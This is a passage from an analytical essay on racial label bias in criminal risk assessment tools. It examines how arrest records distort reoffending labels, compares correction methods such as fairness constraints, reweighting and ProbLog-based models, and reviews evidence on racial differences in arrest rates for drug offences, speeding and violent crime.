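(1 − w)(1 − 2η) + w[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where w is the share of the file that belongs to the group with missing labels. With η at one third, this simplifies to ν < 1/(4w). If white defendants are half of the file, equal opportunity works as long as police miss fewer than half of white reoffenders. If they are 65 percent of it, the limit is 38 percent. Past the limit, the constrained model with the fewest recorded errors flags nobody in either group. The result suits hiring better than criminal justice, because it is strongest when the mislabelled group is a small minority.

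When the only problem is wrong labels, demographic parity recovers the best classifier under the same inequality as equal opportunity. The best classifier in the table flags 265 of 500 people in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails, but this appears to be a mistake in this case. Their counterexample comes from a different model, in which some people are missing from the file, and that changes the share of each group that the classifier flags. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), which extends their work, also derives conditions under which demographic parity succeeds.

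Blum and Stangl's other successful remedy is to reweight only the group with missing labels. The weight for each white defendant with a new arrest is the black odds of arrest divided by the white odds:

(255/245) / (195/305) = 1.63

This raises the white rate to 51 percent and leaves the black rate unchanged, so it fits the case where every arrest is justified. In their model, it correctly classifies defendants as high or low risk but gives the wrong probabilities. The table below assumes that police catch 76.5 percent of white reoffenders at every level of risk.

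| White defendant's chance of a new arrest | True chance of reoffending | Estimate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 29% |
| 39% | 51% | 51% |
| 60% | 78% | 71% |

Reweighting is exactly right for a person of average risk, but it overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, because a weight multiplies the odds of arrest while a constant recording rate multiplies the probability. This would make almost no difference to a tool with a cut-off near 50 percent, but a tool that flags only people with at least a 75 percent chance of reoffending would miss the person in the last row. The corrected loss avoids this error but needs the recording rate as an input.

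Reweighting also fails when two kinds of error cancel out. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, 300 of 1,200 white defendants reoffend. Two thirds of the 900 who don't reoffend are missing from the file, and police fail to arrest half of the 300 who do. The file then shows 150 arrests among 600 people, which matches the true reoffending rate of 25 percent. If black defendants are recorded accurately and also reoffend at 25 percent, the two groups look identical and every weight is 1, but half of the white reoffenders still have the wrong label. An equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the best classifier in such cases if the errors satisfy a longer version of the inequality.

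The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone the classifier flags has the same risk. In the example, flagged white defendants have a true reoffending rate of 67 percent and an arrest rate of 51 percent. The uncorrected model would still flag them all, but it would flag none of them if police missed slightly more than a quarter of white reoffenders. Real risk varies from person to person, so biased labels lead to misclassification of people near the cut-off even when police miss far fewer reoffenders. The 2023 extension relaxes this assumption by letting the chance of a wrong flag differ between people, as long as it stays below a limit that is itself less than one half.

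The more important assumption is that base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that it won't hold everywhere, but they point to crimes that black and white people commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Drug offences are the obvious candidate. The assumption needs much more justification for a tool that predicts arrests of every kind.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

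Recent work has made it easier to match the correction to a theory of what went wrong. The most promising approach for arrest data is *ProbLog4Fairness*, in which Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) write the source of the bias into the model as a short program. They use ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with some probability. For the example, the program would need three rules:

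- A person reoffends with a probability that a neural network predicts from his or her characteristics.
- If a white person reoffends, police miss it with probability 0.235.
- A person has a new arrest if he or she reoffends and police don't miss it.

During training, the software compares the chance of arrest given by the last rule with the arrest records. If the network gives a white defendant a 60 percent chance of reoffending, the program implies a 46 percent chance of arrest. If 50 percent of similar white defendants have a new arrest, training raises the 60 percent estimate. When the tool is put into use, the developer discards the rules about police and keeps the network, which predicts reoffending.

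This uses the same relationship between arrest and reoffending as Fogliato and colleagues' model, so it avoids the distortion that reweighting causes at high and low risks. A developer can also easily extend it, for example by setting separate miss rates for drug and violent offences or adding a rule for false arrests. Its assumptions are easier to read and change than those behind a table of weights. Adriaensen and colleagues' standard set-up assumes that the true outcomes are unrelated to group membership, but a developer can drop that assumption.

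The miss rates have to come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels. Adriaensen and colleagues rule out learning them together with the network, because many combinations of the two would fit the data equally well and some would be biased.

Other researchers try to estimate error rates from the recorded labels alone. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes a method for estimating a table of the chance of each recorded label given each true one. The method safely assumes that a reoffender is more likely than a non-reoffender to have an arrest on record. It also makes the standard assumption that errors depend only on the true outcome. For arrests, this would mean that police are equally likely to catch a person who stole once and a person who stole thirteen times. A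 developer could apply the method to each race separately, but that would only account for differences in error rates between races, not within them.

*GFLC* (2025) is a relabelling method for a harder problem, in which errors depend on people's characteristics as well as on the true outcome. This describes policing better, because neighbourhood and criminal history both affect the chance of arrest. But *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that existing tools for reducing label bias work only if the developer has true labels or already knows what the bias is. For a risk tool, collecting the small sample that Adriaensen and colleagues have in mind would require a county to find out which released people had committed crimes without being caught, perhaps through a confidential survey, and match their answers to arrest records.

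## The case that the data cannot repair themselves

Without a survey of that kind, a developer has only the arrest records. Critics of label correction argue that no method can recover reoffending from those alone. If every new arrest reflects a real offence, the records show only a product, for a whole group as for one person:

rearrest rate = reoffending rate × recording rate

Statisticians call the two rates on the right unidentified, because even unlimited data of the available kind couldn't pin them down.

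### Opposite corrections from the same records

In Broward County, 39 percent of white defendants and 51 percent of black defendants had a new arrest. Here are three of the many possible explanations:

| Explanation | White reoffending rate | White recording rate | Black reoffending rate | Black recording rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reoffending | 60% | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| Equal recording | 52% | 75% | 68% | 75% |
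| Police catch white reoffenders more often | 50% | 78% | 75% | 68% |

If the groups reoffend equally, a developer should close the 12-point gap by raising white defendants' scores relative to black defendants'. If police catch equal shares of each group's reoffenders, the true gap is 16 points, so an accurate correction would widen the 12-point gap. If police catch white reoffenders more often, the true gap in this example is 25 points.

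The explanations also imply different risks for individuals. Suppose a white man and a black man each have a 45 percent chance of a new arrest, and each group's recording rate applies to everyone in it. If the two groups reoffend at the same rate, the white man is more likely to reoffend, at 69 percent against 53 percent. If reoffending is recorded at the same rate in both groups, each man has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. If police catch white reoffenders more often, the black man is more likely to reoffend, at 66 percent against 58 percent.

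The records set a minimum for a group's reoffending rate only if no arrests are false. In that case, the rate can't be lower than the group's rearrest rate, but it could be as high as 100 percent, so the black reoffending rate could be anywhere from 49 points below the white rate to 61 points above it. More facts about each defendant would only divide the groups into smaller ones, each with the same two unknowns.

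A developer who chooses weights to satisfy demographic parity is therefore assuming that the groups reoffend at roughly equal rates. This assumption comes from the developer, not from the data, even though a computer calculates the weights. Equal opportunity doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because reoffending that is missed at random leaves the false negative rates unchanged. This is why Blum and Stangl had to assume equal base rates separately.

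*Requirement 2*, one of a set of standards from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, advises that the right correction depends on what "fair" means in a particular application, which is partly a question of law, policy and ethics. That is good advice for choosing between calibration and equal error rates, but a county can't determine how often police catch reoffenders of each race by choosing a definition of fairness, because that is a matter of fact. *Layers of Bias* (Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues, 2019) warns that data from a racially biased justice system can introduce unmeasurable biases into both the scores and the outcomes used to test them.

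### Estimating the missing offences from COMPAS alone

Some statistical methods are meant to estimate the recording rate from the records. Fogliato and colleagues tried two of them on the COMPAS data in the supplement to their 2020 paper. Both assume that police are equally likely to catch every reoffender of the same race, and each adds an assumption about how predictable reoffending is.

The maximum method assumes that at least one kind of defendant is certain to reoffend, a condition called weak separability. Suppose a model's highest predicted chance of a new arrest for any white defendant is 85 percent. If that defendant is certain to reoffend, the prediction is below 100 percent only because police fail to arrest 15 percent of white reoffenders.

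The average method assumes strong separability, which means that a defendant's characteristics completely determine whether he or she reoffends, so everyone's true chance of reoffending is either 0 or 100 percent. Anyone with a new arrest had a 100 percent chance, so that person's predicted chance of arrest should equal the recording rate. The analyst can estimate the recording rate by averaging the predictions for everyone with a new arrest.

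Fogliato and colleagues fitted separate models for each race, using age, sex, juvenile record and number of prior charges. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data with four kinds of model. The table shows their average estimates of the share of reoffenders whom police missed.

| Model | White, maximum method | Black, maximum method | White, average method | Black, average method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
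| Boosted trees | 13% | 7% | 55% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 18% | 8% | 54% | 42% |
| Nearest neighbours | 12% | 12% | 55% | 43% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 10% | 54% | 42% |

These estimates imply very different rates of reoffending. With the maximum method, 44 to 48 percent of white defendants and 55 to 58 percent of black defendants reoffended. With the average method, the rates are 85 to 87 percent and 88 to 91 percent, which would mean that nearly everyone reoffended and the racial gap almost disappears. The estimated racial difference in recording also depends on the model. With the maximum method, nearest neighbours gives no difference, while logistic regression gives a difference of ten points.

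The arrest records are inconsistent with the average method. If police caught only 45 percent of white reoffenders and were equally likely to catch each one, no group of white defendants could have a rearrest rate much above 45 percent. But 73 percent of white defendants with high COMPAS scores were rearrested.

The racial difference in the average method's estimates is also mostly an artefact of weak prediction. If a useless model gave every white defendant a 39 percent chance of arrest and every black defendant a 51 percent chance, the average method would give estimates of 61 percent for the share of white reoffenders police miss and 49 percent for the share of black ones. That 12-point difference is just the gap in arrest rates. The actual models were right about 66 percent of the time, and the estimates based on them differ by 11 to 12 points between the two groups.

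The maximum method's assumption is less extreme, but we have no good reason to believe it here. Age, sex and a criminal record are unlikely to make anyone certain to reoffend within two years. Suppose police catch every reoffender, and the riskiest kind of defendant has an 87 percent chance of reoffending in the white group and a 92 percent chance in the black group. Using the maximum method, we would wrongly conclude that police miss 13 percent of white reoffenders and 8 percent of black ones.

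If no one is certain to reoffend, the method gives only an upper limit on the missed share, and even that limit holds only if police are equally likely to catch everyone who reoffends. Since police catch frequent offenders more reliably, they could record 85 percent of the riskiest defendants who reoffend while missing most people who reoffend once. The estimates are also unstable because they depend on a single highest prediction. For white defendants, the boosted-tree estimate of 13 percent had a standard deviation of 11 points across the 20 divisions.

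Fogliato and colleagues don't trust these results either, and attribute the higher estimates for white defendants to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold. They also describe a method that can work under a slightly weaker assumption than the maximum method needs, but its estimates may then approach the truth arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

### What the assignment of judges can reveal

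Researchers can estimate one kind of missing outcome without a survey, namely what defendants jailed until trial would have done if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated these outcomes for New York City, where a rota assigns judges to bail hearings. The assignment is close to random, so judges working at the same time and place see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

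The method has three steps:

1. For each judge and each race, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those released who missed a court date or had a new arrest.
2. Compare strict judges with lenient ones. Misconduct rates tend to be higher among the people whom lenient judges release, because strict judges release mostly the safest defendants.
3. Extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for all defendants, including those in jail.

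Using 595,186 cases and 268 judges, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released. They also tested a machine learning tool that did not use race and recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share that judges released. The tool recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the racial gap in its recommendations.

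Most of the difference came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. By the paper's estimates, the tool recommended releasing about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the black defendants. An analysis of released defendants alone gave a difference only 1.2 points smaller, so the result barely depended on recovering the missing outcomes.

In a follow-up, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the same approach to adjust a simpler tool. Before the adjustment, black defendants scored 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, partly because black defendants more often had a prior felony conviction. The researchers measured such differences in each input, subtracted them, and fitted the model again. This removed the gap and reduced the average squared error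 by 12.1 percent. Correcting for jailed defendants alone reduced the error by about 12.5 percent, and the fairness adjustment then increased it slightly.

This is a real repair, but it doesn't fix label bias, because "misconduct" in both papers means a missed court date or a recorded arrest. Courts know who failed to appear, but police don't know about every crime. Suppose 40 percent of each group would commit a crime before trial, and police catch 60 percent of the white offenders and 75 percent of the black offenders. Even if a judge released everyone, the recorded arrest rates would be 24 and 30 percent, not the true 40 percent. To estimate unrecorded crime in the same way, researchers would need to assign released defendants to police forces at random, and at least some of those forces would have to catch nearly every offender.

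The adjusted scores could still be unfair in this example. Suppose that in both groups, the average score is 50 for people with a recorded arrest and 30 for people without one. If police miss offenders at random within each group, the white defendants without an arrest include more offenders with high scores. Without the missed offenders, the average is about 25 for white defendants who committed no crime and 27 for black defendants who committed none. That two-point gap is nearly as large as the one the adjustment removed in New York, and the arrest data would not show it.

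### Mayson's objection to adjusting the algorithm

Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 law review article, that any method of prediction projects past patterns into the future, so a racially unequal past produces racially unequal predictions whichever algorithm is used. She compares prediction to a mirror, and calls adjusting an algorithm to make its predictions more equal "at best superficial" because it bends the mirror and leaves the inequality in place.

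She distinguishes two reasons why arrest rates might differ between groups. One is distortion, her term for arrests that misrepresent how often each group offends. A developer who knew the size of the distortion could correct for it, but she says the size is hardly ever known. Adjusting the data without that knowledge produces a tool that reflects "neither the data nor any demonstrable reality".

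The other reason is a real difference in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty, not to any innate tendency. In that case, she argues, equalising the predictions hides risk. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so a tool that misses more black offenders would mostly fail black victims. She cites a study by Richard Berk in which forcing equal rates of predicted violence caused a tool to miss 92 percent of violent rearrests among white juveniles and 98 percent among black juveniles. But she also reports miss rates of 40 and 50 percent from another parity adjustment in that study, so the share missed depends heavily on the method.

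Mayson also objects that equalising error rates usually requires different cut-offs for each race. If the cut-off were 15 percent for white defendants and 25 percent for black defendants, a white person with a 20 percent risk would be labelled high risk and a black person with the same risk would not. This objection is serious if the percentages measure the risk of reoffending, but much weaker if they measure the risk of arrest. If police catch a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, separate cut-offs may be the only way to treat equal risks of reoffending equally.

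The mirror comparison works less well for label bias than for real differences in offending. Arrest records don't accurately reflect an unequal past, because they combine what people did with what police noticed. Correcting a known recording error would make the records more accurate. So the argument against adjustment depends heavily on Mayson's claim that nobody knows the size of the error, and much less on the nature of prediction.

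### Whether to abandon the tools

Many campaigners have concluded that courts should stop using risk tools, at least before trial. *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* announced a 2018 joint statement objecting to the replacement of money bail with risk tools. For places that keep the tools, *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a page from the same civil rights coalition, asks that they recommend only release or a hearing with strict safeguards, never detention. An inflated score would then lead to a hearing rather than directly to jail.

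The Pretrial Justice Institute had supported pretrial risk assessment tools but reversed its position in *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). It now holds that the tools perpetuate racism in policing and the courts and can't be part of a fair system. But in the same month, the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA, 2020) recommended the tools in its revised standards. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) later defended them against calls for abolition.

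Part of the case for abolishing the tools doesn't depend on label bias. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether the tools usually produce large and lasting reductions in jailing, and that other reforms can reduce jailing without them. It also acknowledges that there is no evidence that the tools make the public less safe. If a county can release most people without scoring them, it has little reason to use a tool with an error it can't measure.

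The identification problem alone is a weaker reason to abandon the tools, because it applies equally to a judge who uses a defendant's arrest history to guess whether they will reoffend. Mayson rejects a return to judges' intuition for this reason, calling it a cloudier mirror that is harder to inspect. But she also argues that if the data can't represent the crimes that matter, neither an algorithm nor a judge should use them to justify detention. Her position is more consistent than scrapping the tool while still asking the judge to predict who will reoffend. A court could follow it by releasing people by default before trial, or by basing a sentence only on the crime already committed.

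### What outside information can add

Defenders of correction can accept the identification argument and still reply that the missing fact can come from outside the arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that studies of self-reported offending, wrongful arrests and wrongful convictions could help narrow their bounds. Mayson has some knowledge of this kind from working as a public defender in New Orleans. She learned that three past arrests were a strong warning sign for a white man but meant little for a black man, because police constantly arrested black men for trivial things. Her experience suggests the direction of the error in New Orleans, but not its size.

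An analyst needs less outside information than the table of three explanations might suggest. To compare the two groups, only the ratio of their recording rates matters:

black reoffending rate / white reoffending rate = (51/39) / (black recording rate / white recording rate)

Since 51/39 is about 1.31, the groups reoffend equally only if police are 31 percent more likely to catch a black reoffender than a white one. Suppose outside studies showed that this difference was between 0 and 15 percent. The black reoffending rate would then be between 14 and 31 percent higher than the white rate. A developer could then rule out full demographic parity as a correction for label bias, even without knowing what share of crime police catch.

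By the same ratio, if a tool labels black defendants high risk at a 50 percent chance of arrest, the equivalent cut-off for white defendants would be between 43 and 50 percent. The choice within that range would affect only white defendants whose chance of arrest falls within it. The county could send their cases for closer review and apply the tool normally to everyone else. Some decisions need even less information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to include a particular input, for instance, requires the signs of two correlations but not their exact size.

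These calculations still assume that the ratio is the same for everyone, but it could be close to 1 for robbery and much higher for drug possession. Outside data can also contain the same error as arrest records. Mayson gives the example of domestic violence. If white victims report it less often, both crime reports and arrests will understate white offending, and a researcher who sees the two match could wrongly conclude that the arrests are unbiased.

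## How unequal is the chance of arrest for the same offence?

Researchers need the ratio of black to white recording rates to judge the direction of label bias. That ratio would have to be 1.31 to explain the whole racial gap in Broward County's rearrest rates. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, review an extensive literature on racial differences in arrest. But they report that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias those differences create in risk tools, and that most tests of the tools in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime.

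Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing arrests with an independent count of offences, called a benchmark. Drug studies mostly use surveys or treatment records, a recent study of speeding used phone data, and studies of violence use victims' descriptions of offenders. The results point to a large difference for drugs, a smaller one for speeding, and a difference in the opposite direction for assault and robbery.

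### Drugs

Black people made up 13.6 percent of the American population in 2010 and nearly 32 percent of those arrested for drug offences. These figures alone can't show unequal enforcement, because the groups might use or sell drugs at different rates. Mitchell and Caudy tested common explanations of this kind in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* and found that differences in drug offending or other offending could not account for the gap.

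Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) roughly estimated the racial disparity in arrests in *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, using the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own drug use, drink-driving and arrests. Among those who admitted these offences, police had arrested black men over 30 about 2.5 times as often as white men of the same age.

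People lie in such surveys, but this distorts the comparison less when the same people report both their drug use and their arrests. Suppose each group has 1,000 drug users, and police arrest 50 in each group. If 800 of the white users and 500 of the black users admit to using drugs, dividing police arrest counts by admitted users gives arrest rates of about 6 and 10 percent, a false gap. Asking the same people about both avoids this error, provided that users with an arrest are as likely to admit their drug use as users without one. If black users mostly admitted it only when they already had an arrest, the 2.5 would be too high.

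The most detailed local study is from Seattle. Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues (2005), in *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race*, compared police reports from January 1999 to April 2001 with two groups of drug users: people exchanging needles at five sites in 2002, and people admitted to publicly funded treatment in 2000, excluding anyone sent by a court. The last column below uses the treatment data to estimate a black user's chance of arrest relative to a white user's.

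| Drug | Black share, needle exchange | Black share, treatment | Black share, possession arrests | Relative chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack cocaine | 16% | 47% | 63% | 1.8 |
| Methamphetamine | 0% | 5% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Marijuana | 6% | 28% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Heroin | 14% | 22% | 14% | 0.6 |

The estimates depend heavily on the benchmark. With the needle exchange data, the ratio for crack would be above 10, but only 32 people in that comparison had bought crack. The treatment data probably understate white drug use, because people with money or insurance can pay for private treatment, so the true ratios may be higher than those in the table. Even so, black heroin users seem to have been less likely to be arrested than white users.

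Most of the disparity came from the police focus on crack. Police made 3,058 arrests for crack possession and 638 for heroin, although more people entered public treatment mainly for heroin (1,673 in 2000) than for crack (1,117). Relative to treatment admissions, arrests for crack were about seven times as common as arrests for heroin. In more than two thirds of undercover purchases, officers asked for crack, and they sometimes turned down heroin or powder cocaine that a dealer offered.

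The pattern for selling was similar. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) found that 64 percent of the people arrested for delivering drugs in Seattle were black. It attributed this to the police focus on crack, outdoor sales and racially mixed areas, and found that neither crime rates nor requests for police help explained that focus. *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett) found that black people made up 67 percent of those arrested for delivering serious drugs in 2005 and 2006, although they were only 8 percent of residents and most sellers of those drugs were white.

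Critics reply that drug users are the wrong benchmark, because police go where residents ask them to go. Black people were evenly represented or underrepresented among those arrested in two Seattle drug markets when the benchmark was drug-related calls to the police. But fewer than 5 percent of those calls led to an arrest, so they may not be a good guide to who was at risk of one. How people buy drugs may also affect their chance of arrest. In a 2002 national survey, black marijuana users were twice as likely as white users to buy outdoors and three times as likely to buy from a stranger.

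This dispute matters for deciding whether the police discriminated, but makes little difference to label bias. Heavier patrols in a neighbourhood inflate the risk scores of people who buy drugs there, even if residents asked for the patrols and every officer behaved properly.

The bigger problem with the Seattle evidence is its age. The racial gap in drug arrests has narrowed significantly as the war on drugs has slowed, according to The Society Pages' summary of a 2020 article by Beckett and Brydolf-Horwitz. A tool trained on recent arrests may therefore have less of this bias than one trained on arrests from 2000. But older arrests stay on people's records and still raise their scores.

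### Speeding

The best recent measurement of unequal enforcement is for speeding, an offence that most risk tools leave out. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 222,838 people who drove for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida between 2017 and 2020. The drivers' phones transmitted their location and speed every ten seconds, and the researchers matched the roughly 19 million readings with state records of speeding tickets.

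Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. Drivers' accident and reoffending records didn't explain the difference. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) also reports no discernible racial difference in speeding.

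This design is useful because a phone measures speed without relying on a victim's memory or a driver's honesty. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), a commentary in *Science*, explains that comparisons with all else equal are especially hard in policing research. It also notes that all the tickets came from the Florida Highway Patrol. City police may behave differently, and Lyft drivers are not typical of people leaving jail.

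If the same inequality applied to every kind of reoffending in Broward County, the true black reoffending rate would be between 2 percent lower and 5 percent higher than the white rate. The recorded black rate is 31 percent higher. But there is no good reason to assume that the inequality found for speeding also holds for burglary or robbery. Both ProPublica and the federal tool PATTERN also exclude ordinary traffic tickets from their outcomes. The finding matters for risk tools mainly because a traffic stop can lead to a search, and a search to a drug or weapons arrest.

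### Assault, robbery, rape and murder

Defenders of the tools prefer to test them against arrests for violent offences because they expect less bias in those arrests. Fogliato and colleagues examined that expectation in a 2021 follow-up, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police describe each incident they know about, including the offender's apparent race and whether they made an arrest. The study covered about 2.7 million simple assaults, 596,000 aggravated assaults and 101,000 robberies in 16 states from 2007 to 2016.

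Police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders for assault and robbery, and about equally likely to arrest them for rape and murder. The assault and robbery results are the opposite of the assumption that threatened the COMPAS findings, which was that police miss more white reoffenders. They support the earlier evidence on these offences that Corbett-Davies and Goel cite.

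A lower arrest rate for black offenders could reflect police putting less effort into cases with black victims, or getting less help from witnesses who distrust them, rather than leniency towards the offenders. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so either problem would mainly reduce arrests of black offenders. That would be unfair to black victims, but in the data it would look like an advantage for black offenders.

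Arrest rates also vary widely from place to place, which can create a racial gap even if each police force arrests black and white assailants at the same rate. Suppose a town's police arrest 60 percent of known assailants and a city's police arrest 40 percent, regardless of race. If 80 percent of white assailants and 30 percent of black assailants are in the town, and the rest are in the city, police overall arrest 56 percent of white assailants and 46 percent of black assailants.

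Researchers usually handle this by controlling for jurisdiction in a regression, which would correctly show no racial gap within either place. But the right comparison depends on the tool. In this example, a tool built for the city alone would have no label bias, but a statewide tool that ignored location would, because its training data would miss a larger share of black assailants than of white ones.

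Fogliato and colleagues also found that the estimated effect of race in the FBI data varied in both size and direction with the characteristics of the crime. A developer therefore has no single number for violent crime to put into the correction formulas.

These data also can't be used to correct a tool because they contain only incidents that police know about, and small differences in reporting could reverse the result. If victims report 40 percent of assaults by white offenders and 46 percent of those by black offenders, and police make arrests in 50 and 45 percent of the reported cases respectively, the overall chance of arrest is 20 percent for white offenders and about 21 percent for black offenders.

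Missing information can also produce a false gap. Suppose white offenders commit 100 robberies and black offenders commit 100, and police make 30 arrests in each group. Police know the race of everyone they arrest, but witnesses can report the race of only 50 of the 70 white robbers and 60 of the 70 black robbers who are not arrested. An analyst who leaves out robbers of unknown race would calculate arrest rates of 38 percent for white robbers and 33 percent for black robbers.

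Finally, the FBI data describe incidents, while a risk tool scores people. The data don't include risk scores or full criminal histories, and if the same unidentified man commits four robberies, nothing in the data links them.

### From arrest rates to risk scores in Harris County

Zilka and colleagues made one of the few attempts to work out what unequal arrest rates do to actual scores. Their method, mentioned earlier, adds simulated offences to the criminal records of people in Harris County, Texas. It has five steps:

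1. Estimate the chance of arrest for each type of crime, separately by race, sex and age group. For drugs and drink-driving, use people's own survey answers. For property crime, assault, robbery and sexual offences, use victims' answers about the offender and any arrest.
2. Divide each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate how many offences it committed.
3. Multiply by λ (lambda), the share of those offences to assign to people already in the county's records, and subtract the known arrests. The remainder is the number of unrecorded offences.
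4. Distribute the unrecorded offences at random within the group, giving more to people who already have arrests for the same crime.
5. Match black and white people by sex, age group and total offences, and compare their risk scores.

For example, a group of 1,000 white men and a group of 1,000 black men might each have 200 drug arrests. If the chance of arrest per offence is 4 percent for the white men and 10 percent for the black men, the white men committed 5,000 drug offences and the black men 2,000. With λ set to 1, the simulation adds an average of 4.8 unrecorded offences per white man and 1.8 per black man. A black man with the same total number of offences as a white man will therefore usually have more arrests on his record, which is what the tools count.

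The researchers sampled 10,000 people from county records for 1992 to 2012 and scored them with four tools. The table shows how much higher black people scored than matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
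| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

A gap of 7.1 percent on the PSA's six-level scale is about a third of a level on average, but it may matter a lot to people near a cut-off. The increase for the new-arrest score was larger for men under 30 (8.3 points) than for women under 30 (1.7 points).

A drug arrest can raise these scores if it leads to a conviction. Under the scoring rules Zilka and colleagues used for the PSA, a past misdemeanour conviction adds one point and a past jail or prison sentence adds two. A person with no other risk factors who was once sentenced to jail for possessing drugs therefore moves from the lowest of the six levels to the third.

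The violent-arrest score also depends partly on drug enforcement, because it adds a point for any past conviction and another for any pending charge, whether or not the offence was violent. A tool can therefore predict a fairly reliable outcome and still use some inputs that depend on where police look for drugs.

If black people have a higher chance of arrest for the same offence, matching on offences instead of arrests will almost always widen the gap in scores, so the study's assumptions largely determine the direction of its result. The study estimates how much the gap widens. That estimate stayed fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues varied λ from 0.3 to 1, changed how strongly past arrests attracted simulated offences, and let past arrests count for between 5 and 20 years. The gap depended more on the tool than on any of these choices. When they multiplied black people's arrest rates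 by five, the gap in the PSA's new-arrest score doubled to 14.2 percent.

The drug estimates are the weakest part of the simulation. The survey gives the share of drug users who were arrested, not the chance of arrest each time someone uses a drug. Each simulated drug offence is therefore closer to a year of drug use than to a single act, which makes it awkward to treat as equivalent to one robbery or theft. The simulation also can't identify which individuals committed the unrecorded offences, so it can estimate average bias but can't correct real people's scores.

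The gap between Hispanic and white people barely changed, rising by at most 0.2 points for any tool. This isn't good evidence that the tools treat Hispanic people fairly, because the victim survey had too little data on Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used the arrest rates for white offenders instead.

The 2022 version of the project directly compared black and white people with the same PSA score. At low scores, black people were estimated to have committed fewer offences on average than white people. At high scores, the result depended on how closely the simulation assumed unrecorded offences were linked to past arrests, and no available data can show how close that link is. So the evidence that the PSA overstates black people's risk is stronger at low scores than at high scores, where courts are most likely to detain people.

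### Which way the bias runs

For a tool that predicts any arrest, the direction of the racial gap in the chance of arrest depends on how much of the reoffending involves drugs. The table below illustrates this by assuming that police arrest 10 percent of white and 25 percent of black drug reoffenders, which matches the survey ratio of 2.5. The assumed rates are 40 percent of both groups for property crime, and 60 percent of white and 55 percent of black reoffenders for violent crime. The table also assumes that each person commits only one type of crime and that the mix of crimes is the same in both groups.

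| Mix of reoffenders (drugs, property, violence) | White reoffenders caught | Black reoffenders caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 26% | 34% | 1.31 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 34% | 39% | 1.13 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| Violence only | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

The bias is large enough to account for the whole racial gap in Broward County's rearrest rates if there is a lot of drug offending, but it nearly disappears if there is little. An all-crime tool therefore most likely overstates black people's risk relative to white people's, though the size of the overstatement could differ a great deal between a county that still enforces drug possession laws and one that has stopped.

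The mix of offences also makes a single correction for each race a poor remedy. A developer who knew the overall ratio in the second row would raise every white person's estimated risk by 13 percent relative to black people's. That correction is too small for people likely to be caught with drugs. It is in the wrong direction for people likely to commit robbery or assault, because police miss more of the black reoffenders in that group.

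A tool that predicts only violent arrests probably has a smaller bias, and it may understate black people's risk. PATTERN's violent scores already underestimate black men's risk of violent arrest relative to white men's. Suppose that 20 percent of white men and 25 percent of black men with the same score are arrested for a new violent offence. With the recording rates in the table, the true rates of violent reoffending would be 33 and 45 percent, so the score would underestimate black men's relative risk by 12 percentage points instead of five.

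I would put much less weight on this second conclusion than on the one about drugs.

The evidence on violence covers only incidents that police knew about, and the difference would disappear if assaults by black offenders were reported slightly more often.

### What data would settle it

Zilka and colleagues call for local estimates of arrest rates in the short term and, in the long term, studies that follow the same people's offending and arrests over time. For a risk tool, the most useful study would give the confidential survey suggested earlier to people who already have scores. Researchers could then calculate the recording rate for each race among people with similar scores, separately for drugs, property crime and violence.

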